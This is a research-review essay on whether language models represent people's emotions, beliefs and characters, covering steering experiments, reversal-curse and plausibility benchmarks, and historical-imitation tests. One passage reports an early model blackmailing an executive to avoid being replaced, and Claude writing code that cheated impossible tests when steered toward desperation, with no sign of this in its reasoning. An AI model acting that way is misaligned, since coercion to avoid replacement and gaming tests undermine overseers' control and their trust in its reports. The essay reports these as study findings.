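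For other tests, the researchers wrote 16 passages that gave two people different emotions and later referred to each person again. When a word like "her" stood for a calm friend, the "calm" direction became active in the later layers, while the direction for the other person's emotion stayed low. A static embedding of "her" couldn't do this, because it is the same in every passage. As with the jug and the wine, the model seems to retrieve information about a person when the text mentions them again.

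Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a record of how a speaker feels that persists while the speaker hides the feeling or talks about something else. A probe chose the right hidden emotion out of 15 in 76 per cent of invented dialogues, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotion, so the researchers didn't trust it. They found better evidence of a direction for deflected emotion, as when a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make him angry. Beethoven did something similar when he blamed absent-mindedness for missing a remark, but recognising that someone is hiding a feeling is easier than working out why.

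Steering showed that the emotion directions affect what Claude does. The researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of 64 activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. Steering with "blissful" while Claude processed an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points, enough for Claude to choose it about 77 per cent of the time over one that had been rated equally. Steering with "hostile" lowered the rating by an average of 303 points. Claude states these preferences as its own, so they don't show how well it understands other people's.

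In another experiment, an early version of the model played an assistant at a fictional company. It learned that it would soon be replaced, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him 22 per cent of the time. Steering it slightly towards "desperate" raised this to 72 per cent. Steering it away from "desperate" by the same amount lowered it to zero, as did steering it towards "calm". Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so a single scale from pleasant to unpleasant can't explain the results.

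In seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, steering Claude from strongly against "desperate" to strongly towards it raised the rate of cheating from about 5 to 70 per cent. One task required Claude to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. When steered towards "desperate", it wrote a program that checked only ten numbers, assumed the rest followed the same pattern and used a formula for the total. Its written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation.

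Claude cut a corner while writing in calm prose. If the direction had only made words associated with "desperate" more likely, Claude would probably have written about panic and urgency. The direction therefore connects desperation to behavior, as a concept of desperation should. Claude may have learned this connection from the many stories in which desperate people act recklessly, but people also learn part of what they know about desperation from stories.

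In the blackmail and programming experiments, though, the steered character was the assistant that Claude plays. To test whether the model has a concept of another person, the researchers would have to strengthen its representation of "ashamed" only where a story mentions one man at a dinner. If the model then predicted that he would decline the next invitation but his neighbour would still accept, it would be using the emotion to predict that man's behaviour.

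## What happens when association and the right answer disagree

Steering requires access to a model's activations. Researchers who can see only its answers can still learn a lot by asking questions where word associations lead to the wrong answer.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and word associations lead to the right answer on 90 of them. A program that only follows associations scores 90. So does a program that understands the subject but makes a random mistake on one question in ten. On the other ten questions, the first program scores 0 and the second about 9. Hanson's exam questions and the altered false-belief stories use cases like these ten, where association leads to the wrong answer, and other researchers have built much larger sets of such cases.

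### Laptops that buy teachers

*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested five language models on 1,215 pairs of short sentences about who did what to whom. In one pair, a teacher buys a laptop in one sentence and the laptop buys the teacher in the other. In another pair, a nanny tutors a boy or the boy tutors the nanny. Both sentences in these pairs contain the same words, so counting which words appear together can't distinguish them. A model got a pair right if it gave the more plausible sentence the higher probability. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model got right in the main set.

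| | Other sentence impossible (laptop buys teacher) | Other sentence mostly just unlikely (boy tutors nanny) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 95 |
| RoBERTa | 98 | 78 |
| MPT | 97 | 84 |
| BERT | 95 | 77 |
| GPT-2 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-J | 93 | 75 |

The high scores on impossible events are weaker evidence than they seem, because a much simpler program also scored well. Kauf and colleagues tested one that combined static embeddings with counts of which subjects and objects usually go with which verbs. It got 90 per cent of the impossible pairs right, presumably because the buyers in its texts were nearly always people. On the unlikely pairs it did no better than chance, and the best of the simple programs reached only 62 per cent. The language models' advantage is therefore clearest on the unlikely pairs, although they scored lower on those.

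People also found the unlikely pairs less clear-cut. On a scale from 0 to 1, their plausibility ratings for the two sentences differed by an average of 0.78 when one event was impossible, but by only 0.38 when it was unlikely. People scored perfectly on impossible events partly because the researchers excluded participants who did not rate the possible versions clearly higher. Larger models did better on the unlikely pairs, but even MPT, with 30 billion parameters, scored well below people.

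When Kauf and colleagues put the sentences into the passive, the models' scores changed little. The scores were less consistent when synonyms replaced the words, as in "The instructor purchased the computer". Someone thinking about the event should judge both wordings alike, so this suggests the models' scores depended partly on the particular words.

### An explorer and a brake

In all these pairs the right answer was also the typical event, the kind people often write about. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) instead compared odd but possible events with impossible ones. In one pair, either an explorer or a brake gives a car a parking ticket. Only the explorer could do this, but "brake" is a word that goes with cars.

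In another of their sentences, the subject discovers the cure for a disease. The typical subject is "the doctor". A guest could also discover a cure, but the word "guest" has little to do with disease. Neither medication nor a stamp could discover one, though "medication" is related to the rest of the sentence. The table shows the percentage of sentence pairs in which six models gave the possible sentence the higher probability, over 154 English pairs of each kind.

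| | Doctor or stamp | Doctor or medication | Guest or stamp | Guest or medication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 | 98.1 | 79.4 | 31.0 |
| Mistral NeMo | 100.0 | 95.5 | 78.7 | 31.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 98.7 | 92.3 | 82.6 | 41.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100.0 | 93.5 | 74.8 | 16.8 |
| BLOOM 560M | 98.7 | 89.0 | 84.5 | 41.3 |
| BLOOM 7B | 99.4 | 94.2 | 79.4 | 38.1 |

The researchers also tested models from the mGPT, OLMo, Qwen, SmolLM, XGLM and Yi families. In the hardest comparison (last column), every model scored between 17 and 43 per cent, which is worse than guessing. In Mandarin, one model scored exactly 50 per cent and the others scored lower.

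Size didn't help much. The smallest BLOOM model did better than the largest, the older Gemma models did better than the newer ones, and size made little difference among the Qwen models. Michaelov and colleagues also tested the Pythia models at different points in training. Over training, the largest, with 12 billion parameters, went from preferring "doctor" to "medication" 43 per cent of the time to 92 per cent, but its preference for "guest" over "medication" fell from 46 to 29 per cent. The "guest" score never rose above chance in any of the Pythia models, although one would expect it to start rising at some point if knowledge of what is possible merely lagged behind association. All the Pythia models are small by current standards, however.

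These are probabilities of sentences, however, not answers to questions. A language model estimates what people write, and hardly anyone writes that a guest discovered a cure or that medication did. Michaelov and colleagues also found that a model was more likely to be right when the possible word was common, though how common a word is has no bearing on whether the event could happen. They tested only base models, which are trained only to predict text. A chatbot asked whether a brake can issue a parking ticket might well answer no, even if its base model gives that sentence the higher probability.

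Likelihood is a crude measure of what people know too. According to *Shades of Zero* (2025), people rate impossible and inconceivable events as about equally unlikely, both close to zero, yet can easily tell them apart. Models may have a similar ability. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) describes directions in models' activations that distinguish such categories of event better than the models' output probabilities do. The parking-ticket result therefore shows that association can outweigh possibility in a model's predictions, but not that the model has no representation of what is possible.

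### When the right answer is an unlikely string of words

Some tasks have one right answer, regardless of what people usually write. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues argued that models trained to predict text do better on such tasks when the right answer is a probable string of words. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages written in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words, but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one, even though the decoding rule was the same.

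A person would also find the likely messages easier to decode, because she could guess the end of a word from its beginning. But if she knew the rule, she could decode nonsense too, given time. McCoy and colleagues later tested OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers. It did much better than earlier models, and the extra reasoning reduced the effect of likely wording. But o1 was still more accurate when the answer was probable, and it needed less written reasoning to reach those answers.

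### Facts that work in only one direction

A person who learns that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* can usually say both what Hawthorne composed and who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a language model may be able to do only one of these.

Hawthorne and his music are fictional, so they could not have been in any model's earlier training data. The researchers trained GPT-3 further on 30 facts that put the name first and 30 that put the description first, each in 30 different wordings. They also included facts about other fictional people in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed.

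| Order during training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |

After training on sentences that put a name before a description, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one when the question began with the description. It had not learned even a weak association from the description to the name. The same failure occurred with other model sizes, other training settings and a larger set of facts.

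Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it identified a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33 per cent of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son when given her name. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the training text gave the names in each order. Training may also have made GPT-4 avoid questions about private individuals, although Llama models without such training showed the same imbalance.

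The result is hard to explain under two of the three positions on what models learn. A model with a concept of Hawthorne should be able to recall the fact whether the prompt begins with his name or with "the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", since both refer to the same man. PMI is also symmetric, so thirty sentences that contain both "Hawthorne" and "Abyssal Melodies" would strengthen the link equally in both directions. GPT-3 had learned what to write after a particular beginning, which is narrower than either a concept or plain co-occurrence.

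Berglund and colleagues suggested that the cause is how models are trained. A model that reads "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of" is trained to predict the title that follows, so training changes how it responds to the name. Because the name comes before the title, nothing trains the model to produce the name from the title. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves this for a very simplified transformer. Training it on facts in one order leaves the weights for the other order at zero, so the right answer scores no higher than the wrong ones.

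If this explanation is correct, models that learn to fill in gaps anywhere in a sentence should have less trouble. *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) reports that BERT, which learns this way, was immune to the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives a similar account of some newer models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right.

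Training on more text does not reliably fix this problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that most facts are rare even in trillions of tokens, so many will appear in only one order. They trained models on both ordinary text and the same text with its words reversed but names kept intact, which greatly improved answers to reversed questions. But Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found little evidence that such methods give a model one representation of a fact that works in both directions. Their probes suggested that models store each direction separately. A model that has stored both can answer both questions without having the single idea of Hawthorne that a person would have.

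Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the celebrity test on 2026 models. These models would probably do better on famous people, because their training text is more likely to contain the facts in both orders. The failure applies only to facts a model learned in training. When the researchers put the sentence about a person in the prompt, GPT-4 easily inferred the reverse. A model that can't recall whose childhood friend a minor figure was may answer easily if the prompt includes a page of biography.

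### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 people on social media began sharing a question that many chatbots got wrong. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away, and the chatbot has to say whether to walk or drive. Short distances are usually associated with walking, but the car has to be at the car wash. According to *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), only five of 53 models in a follow-up test answered correctly every time.

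Li and colleagues also noticed that a model can give the right answer for different reasons. It may say "drive" because it has taken into account that the car must be at the car wash, or because it defaults to driving as the safer answer to such questions. One can distinguish these by asking about walking to the car wash to buy a gift card, which doesn't require a car. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios of this kind, each with a version that has a hidden requirement and a version in which a tiny change, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, removes it. The table shows how often, in per cent, people and five of the ten models chose the action that the requirement calls for.

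| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 |

A perfect test-taker would score 100 in the first column and 0 in the second. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement but often obeyed one that wasn't there, much as some models expected every character in a false-belief story to be mistaken. Still, the strongest models changed their answers in most scenarios when the relevant fact changed, which a program that always followed the obvious cue could not do. (The comparison slightly flatters people, because the researchers kept only scenarios on which human raters largely agreed.)

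A second experiment suggests how some models reach these answers. Li and colleagues varied the distance to a car wash and to a coffee shop from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and measured how strongly seven open models preferred "walk" to "drive" for each trip. If a model treats the presence of the car as a requirement at the car wash, it should favour driving there at every distance. Instead, the preference for walking faded with distance in almost the same way for both trips, and was lower for the car wash by a roughly constant amount. Six of the seven models switched from walking to driving to the car wash somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

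The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right answer at every distance, but only because it showed little preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. These models behaved as if they gave each clue a fixed weight and added up the weights. However, they had to answer at once, and a model that reasons in writing first might treat the car differently.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,145 requests that look like calculation problems but hide an impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and declined to make a plan for 54.8 per cent of the requests. GPT-5.5 did so for 45.5 per cent, and eight of the twelve models scored below 30 per cent. These figures don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept revising the requests to make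 a strong model fail.

GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but went along with the request anyway in 44 per cent of cases. When Wu and colleagues removed the original task and asked models that had done this about the relevant fact, the models could often supply it. The same gap between having information and using it appeared when models recognised that a shopper was unaware of the mould in her crisps but predicted that she would report it.

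### People take shortcuts too

Defenders of language models can reply that people also follow associations when they aren't paying attention. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though they know the ark was Noah's, and we don't conclude from this mistake that they have no concept of Moses.

There is some experimental evidence that people also rely on word associations as they read. In a 2012 study described by Michaelov and colleagues, participants read about someone visiting an art museum and waiting "in a long ...". "Painting" and "toothbrush" make equally little sense as the next word, but readers' reactions showed that they expected "painting" more. When people have time to judge, they rely much more on what is possible. In another study, participants read about a camper who needed a pillow and filled an old sweater. They rated filling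 it with leaves as more sensible than filling it with water, although both are unusual.

A sentence probability seems closer to a reader's first reaction than to a considered judgement, so it would be unfair to compare the models' preference for "brake" with what people say after thinking about it. A fairer comparison uses models that have had a chance to reconsider, and the evidence on those is mixed. Wu and colleagues report that simple changes to the prompt largely closed the gap on their requests. But every one of those requests contained a trap, so a model could score better just by becoming more suspicious, whereas a person who has just realised her mistake about Moses does not usually start doubting that Noah had an ark. In Li and colleagues' paired scenarios, only one of twelve comparisons showed that a prompt had made a model better at telling when a requirement applied. One prompt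 that had raised GPT-5.4's score by 9 points on an earlier set of questions didn't help at all on the pairs.

Inattention is a poor explanation of the reversal curse. People also find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards, and many experiments confirm that backward recall is more difficult. But Berglund and colleagues know of no human failure as complete as GPT-3's. Someone who had read thirty sentences about Uriah Hawthorne and *Abyssal Melodies* might forget his name but would probably recognise it in a list, whereas GPT-3 gave it no higher probability than any other name.

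## Whether models can speak for people of the past

A language model asked to write as a person of the past can sound old just by using words associated with old writing. But its answer also has to fit what someone of that time and standing could know, what she believed, and what she wanted her readers to think. This task tests whether models have concepts of people more directly than the earlier tests, because it involves ability, belief and desire together.

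In 1922, for example, the nationalist historian Baman Das Basu discussed how much the British official Thomas Macaulay had done to bring Western education to India. Basu pointed out that the Hindu College had existed long before Macaulay wrote his minute on the subject. A British government report of 1882, by contrast, says Macaulay's advocacy was decisive. Both passages sound old, so to tell which one Basu would have written, one has to know that an Indian nationalist had reason to give Indians the credit.

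### What Chronologic tests

Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Chronologic*, a set of 866 questions about English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. They took nearly all the right answers from 187 texts of the period, including diaries, letters, trial records, textbooks and novels. They avoided famous authors because a model might have memorised their words. To check for memorisation, they removed unguessable names from passages in 16 of the texts and asked four models to restore them. The models failed in all 240 attempts.

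Each question comes with a description of the writer or publication. There are five main kinds:

- 359 questions ask for a missing phrase, sentence or opening sentence of a paragraph.
- 158 ask for a short passage, such as what *The Theosophical Forum* might have written in 1903 about the fate of the soul.
- 115 ask for a line of dialogue, given a description of a character in a novel and the situation.
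- 172 ask for facts or for conclusions from given information, as in a problem about a lathe from an 1895 textbook.
- 62 ask for something the writer could not have known. A radio hobbyist's textbook of 1924 could not explain the advantage of ferrite rod antennas, which did not exist until the 1940s, so the right answer is "insufficient information".

The dialogue questions come closest to testing whether a model has concepts of people. In one, from an 1892 novel set in Alaska, an arrogant man called Yealh-neddy has cut a captive girl's bonds and tells an old woman to heal her. In the novel he adds, "I shall want her then", meaning when he comes back. In one of the wrong answers, he demands that she be healed "lest the sea claim her". This answer includes the right facts and sounds archaic, but it makes him seem concerned for the girl, whereas in the novel he plans to collect her.

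### How to score an imitation

Underwood and colleagues score models in two ways. In *likelihood scoring*, they check whether a model gives the real answer a higher probability than several wrong ones. In *free generation*, the model writes its own answer, and a Claude model judges it against the others. Separate programs measure how well the style fits the date.

For the 346 hardest questions, including all the passages and dialogue, the judge compares the new answer with each real and wrong answer in turn. A formula like the one used for chess ratings converts the results into a strength for each answer:

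P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(strength of B − strength of A))

One of these questions concerns an American army engineer who discussed in 1861 whether rifled guns would replace smooth-bore ones. GPT-4o wrote that both would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". Its answer had a strength of −1.65, while two passages by the engineer had strengths of 4.33 and 1.40. The formula gives GPT-4o's answer about a 5 per cent chance of beating even the weaker passage. Underwood and colleagues think the answer probably lost because it implied too confidently that rifled guns would win in the end, which an engineer could not have known in 1861.

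The scale is set so that a real passage scores 90 out of 100 on average. Six human readers agreed with the automatic ranking 68.9 per cent of the time and with one another 66.7 per cent of the time, so the automatic ranking is about as reliable as a person's, though people find the task difficult.

### Old words and fitting answers

Vintage models, which are trained only on text from before a chosen date, did best on likelihood. The table shows the percentage of the time that each of four models gave the real answer the highest probability. Talkie-1930 is a vintage model, and the Qwen models were trained mostly on modern text.

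| | Missing text | Passages and dialogue | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, further trained on period text | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |

Modern models can score worse than random guessing here because they assign higher probabilities to wrong answers in modern prose than to right answers in old prose. A little training on period text raised the smaller Qwen model's score on missing text by 28 points, but its score on passages and dialogue by only 5. Learning the period's style evidently helps much more with the first task than with the second.

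The order reverses in free generation. The next table gives scores out of 100, and its last column measures only whether the style fits the date.

| | Missing text | Passages and dialogue | Knowledge and inference | Style fits the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, chat version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8 | 60.9 | 98.2 | 76.7 |
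| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4, wrong writer described | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 | 91.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 |

GPT-6 Astra matches the style of a given year almost perfectly, yet scores nearly 20 points below real passages on what such a person would have written. So a model can sound right without fitting the person. Underwood and colleagues conclude that no model is fully persuasive yet, and that readers can still tell the output is pastiche. But the best score on passages and dialogue rose from 26 to almost 72 in two years, and they see no sign that progress has to stop there. (They did not score any Claude models, because Claude was the judge.)

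To produce the row for the wrong writer, they shuffled the descriptions so that GPT-5.4 answered each question as an unsuitable person. Its score on passages and dialogue fell by 14 points, which shows that the model uses the description. It still scored 54, which suggests that much of the score depends on other things, such as sensible content and period prose, although the questions often hint at who is speaking.

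### Recognising a bad imitation

Underwood and colleagues also showed models their own answers that had scored below half marks, each next to the real answer. Reasoning models picked the real one 71 to 84 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They seem to hold more information about the period than they use in their writing. Similarly, models that identified a shopper as unaware of the mould still predicted that she would report it.

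A model could instead be choosing the real passage because it doesn't read like chatbot writing, without noticing anything wrong with the beliefs in the model-written answer. People wrote the real passages, and the newest GPT models scored below 30 out of 100 on a measure of how well their prose passed for human writing.

In an informal trial, Claude Opus 5 had to find two impostors among four sentences about sleeves, supposedly from an American ladies' magazine of the 1870s. It rejected one for naming no fabric or type of sleeve, reasoning that a real fashion column names things so that readers know what to ask for in a shop. This inference was correct, and it drew on the writer's purpose as well as style. Underwood and colleagues caution that models' accounts of their own deductions are rather theatrical, so Claude may not have reached its answer this way.

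Comparing two passages is also easier than judging one alone, even for specialists. In an earlier study by three of the same researchers, *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), three experts judged whether passages by models were plausible for 1914. They agreed 79.4 per cent of the time, but they called passages plausible twice as often as implausible, so two people guessing in those proportions would have agreed about 56 per cent of the time. All three found the task difficult, and often had to look things up or decide how ethnocentric a writer of 1914 should sound. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) likewise treats expert opinion as useful but insufficient for judging historical accuracy.

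The models' most common fault in writing is exaggerating the differences between the past and the present. In their imitations of nineteenth-century novels, characters say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women are excessively pious.

Word association could easily produce this fault. Suppose "thee" appears in 2 per cent of Victorian conversations and 0.02 per cent of modern ones. It is then a strong sign of the period because it is a hundred times as common in Victorian conversations, even though 98 per cent of them lack it. A model that relies on such signs will use "thee" far too often. A writer who understood a farmer's daughter in 1880 would mostly have her talk about the farm, since she did not think of herself as Victorian. Later training could also contribute, if the people who rate models' answers like colourful characters.

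### Learning a period from its own text

A modern model has been trained on text written after the period it is meant to represent, so its developers can only instruct it to disregard later events. Vintage models avoid this problem because their training data contains no later text, which also makes them a good test of how much a model can learn from a period's writing. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained Talkie-1930, a vintage model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. They transcribed the scanned pages with older software because newer AI systems can insert modern facts into the text.

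Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe a smaller model, TypewriterLM, in *A Language Model from 1913*. It has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. Modern people or models usually write the example questions and answers needed to turn a model into a chatbot. Luo and colleagues instead built every answer from the words of a passage written before the cutoff, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "thou".

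They then checked in two ways whether later knowledge had leaked in, using a list of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The first check measures how surprised the model is by a sentence describing each event. It uses the same penalty as training, converted to bits and divided by the length of the text:

bits per byte = total penalty / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

For three vintage models, surprise began to rise around the cutoff and stayed higher afterwards. For a modern Llama model it stayed level throughout.

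In the second check, the model must explain an event and give its year. Talkie's chat version did this correctly for 34.5 per cent of events before its cutoff and for none after it. On a looser standard that ignores the year, it explained 53.3 per cent of earlier events correctly and 0.9 per cent of later ones. The best version of TypewriterLM managed 6.2 per cent before its cutoff and 0.1 per cent after it on the strict standard. On that standard, both models also failed on most events from before their cutoffs, so failing on a later event is weak evidence that the event was missing from a model's training data.

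Some later text got into the training data. Talkie can name the American president of 1936. TypewriterLM had information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both pieces of information to journals that the library catalogue dated by the year of their first issue.

In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) describes a first attempt at a Chinese model that went wrong because books were misdated. A program dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines, and it mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, for the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. When Liu gave the resulting model a list of reigns ending with the one current in 1840, it continued with the next reign.

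Liu rebuilt the collection and trained a new model. Relative to a modern model, its surprise was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820, while the same ratio for modern general-purpose models was about 1. A search of the books still found at least four written after 1840, along with twentieth-century editors' notes, none of which the surprise tests had revealed. Luo and colleagues worry that later social values could also enter undetected. That would harm a model's imitation of people more than a stray fact about Czechoslovakia would.

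Models learn something about ordinary life from old text. Luo and colleagues asked models to choose a sensible continuation of an everyday scene, such as baking or fishing, from four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. When they rewrote the scenes in older prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0. Talkie scored 52.3. Tests in modern English therefore underrate vintage models, though the modern model still did best.

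A vintage model doesn't necessarily write like someone from a particular point in the past. Talkie's answers in Chronologic sounded about 13 years too recent on average, probably because more of its training text comes from the later decades. That text spans a century of people who disagreed with one another, and the model still has to infer which of them to imitate. Talkie is also small and follows instructions poorly, so we can't tell from its low scores in free generation how well a much larger vintage model would write.

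### Talking to a model from 1930

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) used Talkie to study people alive today. Surveys show that people tend to think their ancestors were kinder and more honest, although repeated surveys give little sign of a decline. In the study, 240 participants chatted with either Talkie or GPT-5.5, then predicted whether that model would call each of four morally contested situations good, bad or neither, and what reasons it would give. Afterwards, the Talkie group showed less of the illusion of moral decline than the GPT-5.5 group and reported more reflection.

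This result is about the participants, and Yakura and colleagues say that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people in 1930 believed. They add that no available model differs from Talkie only in its training cutoff. Participants learned what kind of model they had after giving their first opinions, so some may have changed their minds because they believed they were hearing views from 1930. A small model's clumsy reasoning might also give participants a poor impression of the morals of people in 1930.

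### Darwin, Lister and other named people

Chronologic tests models on kinds of writers, such as an Indian historian in the 1920s. A person concept concerns one individual, and the evidence about individuals is thinner. Early attempts show that a model can easily stay within the limits of someone's knowledge but miss his character. In a sample conversation from *Character-LLM* (2023), a model trained to play Socrates says it hasn't heard of ChatGPT. After a two-sentence explanation, it agrees that ChatGPT sounds like a useful tool, whereas Plato's Socrates would have asked questions before agreeing.

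In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a model that plays a person also reasons from that person's mistaken beliefs. The roles were ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five general types from past eras. For each role, they collected 120 statements that are false today but that the person would have accepted. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through an invisible aether. They matched these with false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected.

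Given only a written description of a person, Llama 3.3 70B answered as that person every time it was asked for details such as its name and birthplace. The researchers also trained versions of the model on 300 in-character answers for each person. They had these versions assert a statement, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The trained models defended the person's false beliefs only 14.2 per cent of the time, and used them in reasoning about later questions 34.5 per cent of the time.

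The same models defended 64.9 per cent of statements that the person believed and that are still true. A scientist might reasonably hesitate when told that experts disagree, but the challenge was the same for true and false beliefs, so whether the character backed down apparently depended on modern knowledge. Models make the same mistake when they simulate ten-year-olds and give answers that only the model knows. However, they defended only 0.5 per cent of the false statements that the person would have rejected, so they had some record of who believed what.

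More thorough training used a description of the character's outlook and self-descriptions written in his voice. This raised the rate at which the model defended his false beliefs to 62.3 per cent, and the rate for false statements he would have rejected to 13.5 per cent. A truth probe was scaled so that typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1. Its scores for his false beliefs rose by 0.12, compared with 0.05 after the simpler training.

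A model with a good concept of Darwin could still show only a small shift on the probe, just as a historian can know that Darwin believed in the aether without believing in it herself. But the character went wrong by abandoning beliefs that Darwin would have kept. The test also has a weakness as history, because Claude models wrote and checked the statements, and it measures little of what Darwin wanted.

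In *Speaking with the Past*, DaCosta (2025) compared a simulated person with documents. He built a version of Joseph Lister, the pioneer of antiseptic surgery, from GPT-4o and a collection of sources that included Lister's own writings. The answers were faithful to Lister's tone and mostly stayed within his lifetime, with occasional slips about dates and some embellishment. The system could look up Lister's writings as it answered, so this is better evidence that it could use them than that it could work out what he would have said on a new subject.

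Other projects keep a person's voice separate from his reasons. In *AI Founding Fathers* (2025), one part of the system works out an argument and another rewrites it in the style of an American founder. Another model then judges which of two such arguments is better, but this judgment can't show whether the founder would have made either.

Researchers have measured more closely how well models imitate individual scholars whose work can be checked. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) reports that models matched a scholar better when they had seen his earlier research than when they had seen someone else's. But human judges classed at least 89 per cent of the outputs as imitating what the scholar had done without successfully transferring how he thought. The judges agreed only moderately, and it is hard to say what a successful transfer would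 look like.

Documents are a better test of an impersonation than an audience's judgment. According to 404 Media, researchers had GPT-4 Turbo impersonate 112 public figures before the 2024 British election, and people found its answers more authentic than the figures' real ones. Someone who judges Beethoven by his reputation might likewise prefer a model that is rude to every guest to the real man, who met his friend Breuning almost every day.

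The fairest test would use letters that are not in any model's training data. A researcher could give a model everything a person wrote up to some month, describe a choice he then faced, and compare the model's prediction with what he did and the reason he gave. The baseline would be a program that predicts only from what similar people usually do. Results from such tests on named historical figures are hard to find.

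### Whether texts can give us minds

Some researchers hope that models trained on old text can do more than write convincing prose. Underwood and colleagues cite Michael Varnum and others, who think such models might reproduce the "collective mentality" of the people who wrote the text, and could stand in for them in psychological studies. Daniel Göttlich and colleagues hope, more modestly, for research assistants whose knowledge matches the period. Underwood and colleagues contrast Varnum's view with a 2026 paper in which Thierry Poibeau doubts that a model of texts is a model of the minds behind them.

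There are good reasons to doubt that models can speak for people of the past. Most people in 1850 published nothing, and those who did were disproportionately from the elite. People also write for an audience, and leave out what they are ashamed of or what everyone knows. A model may also smooth over the differences between the writers it was trained on. Even a perfect "collective mentality" would not describe any particular person. For example, knowing what Viennese composers generally wanted would not explain why one of them stayed at home.

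Researchers who use these models mostly respond by making more modest claims. Underwood and colleagues want to represent past writing practices. They suggest taking a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book and measuring how the probability a model assigns to it changes with the date, country and genre in the description given to the model. This would show how manners changed in print, but they say no model is accurate enough for it yet. Yakura and colleagues say that a vintage model makes it possible to get responses to new questions from a limited historical record.

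Underwood and colleagues also doubt that a model can represent the past well only if its training data leaves out later events. They appeal to the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who thought historical understanding comes from a meeting between the past and the reader's own time. The scores in free generation support them so far, because the best imitations came from models whose training data included later events. A historian also understands Beethoven with hindsight. She knows that he went deaf, and has to work out what he did and didn't expect in 1801.

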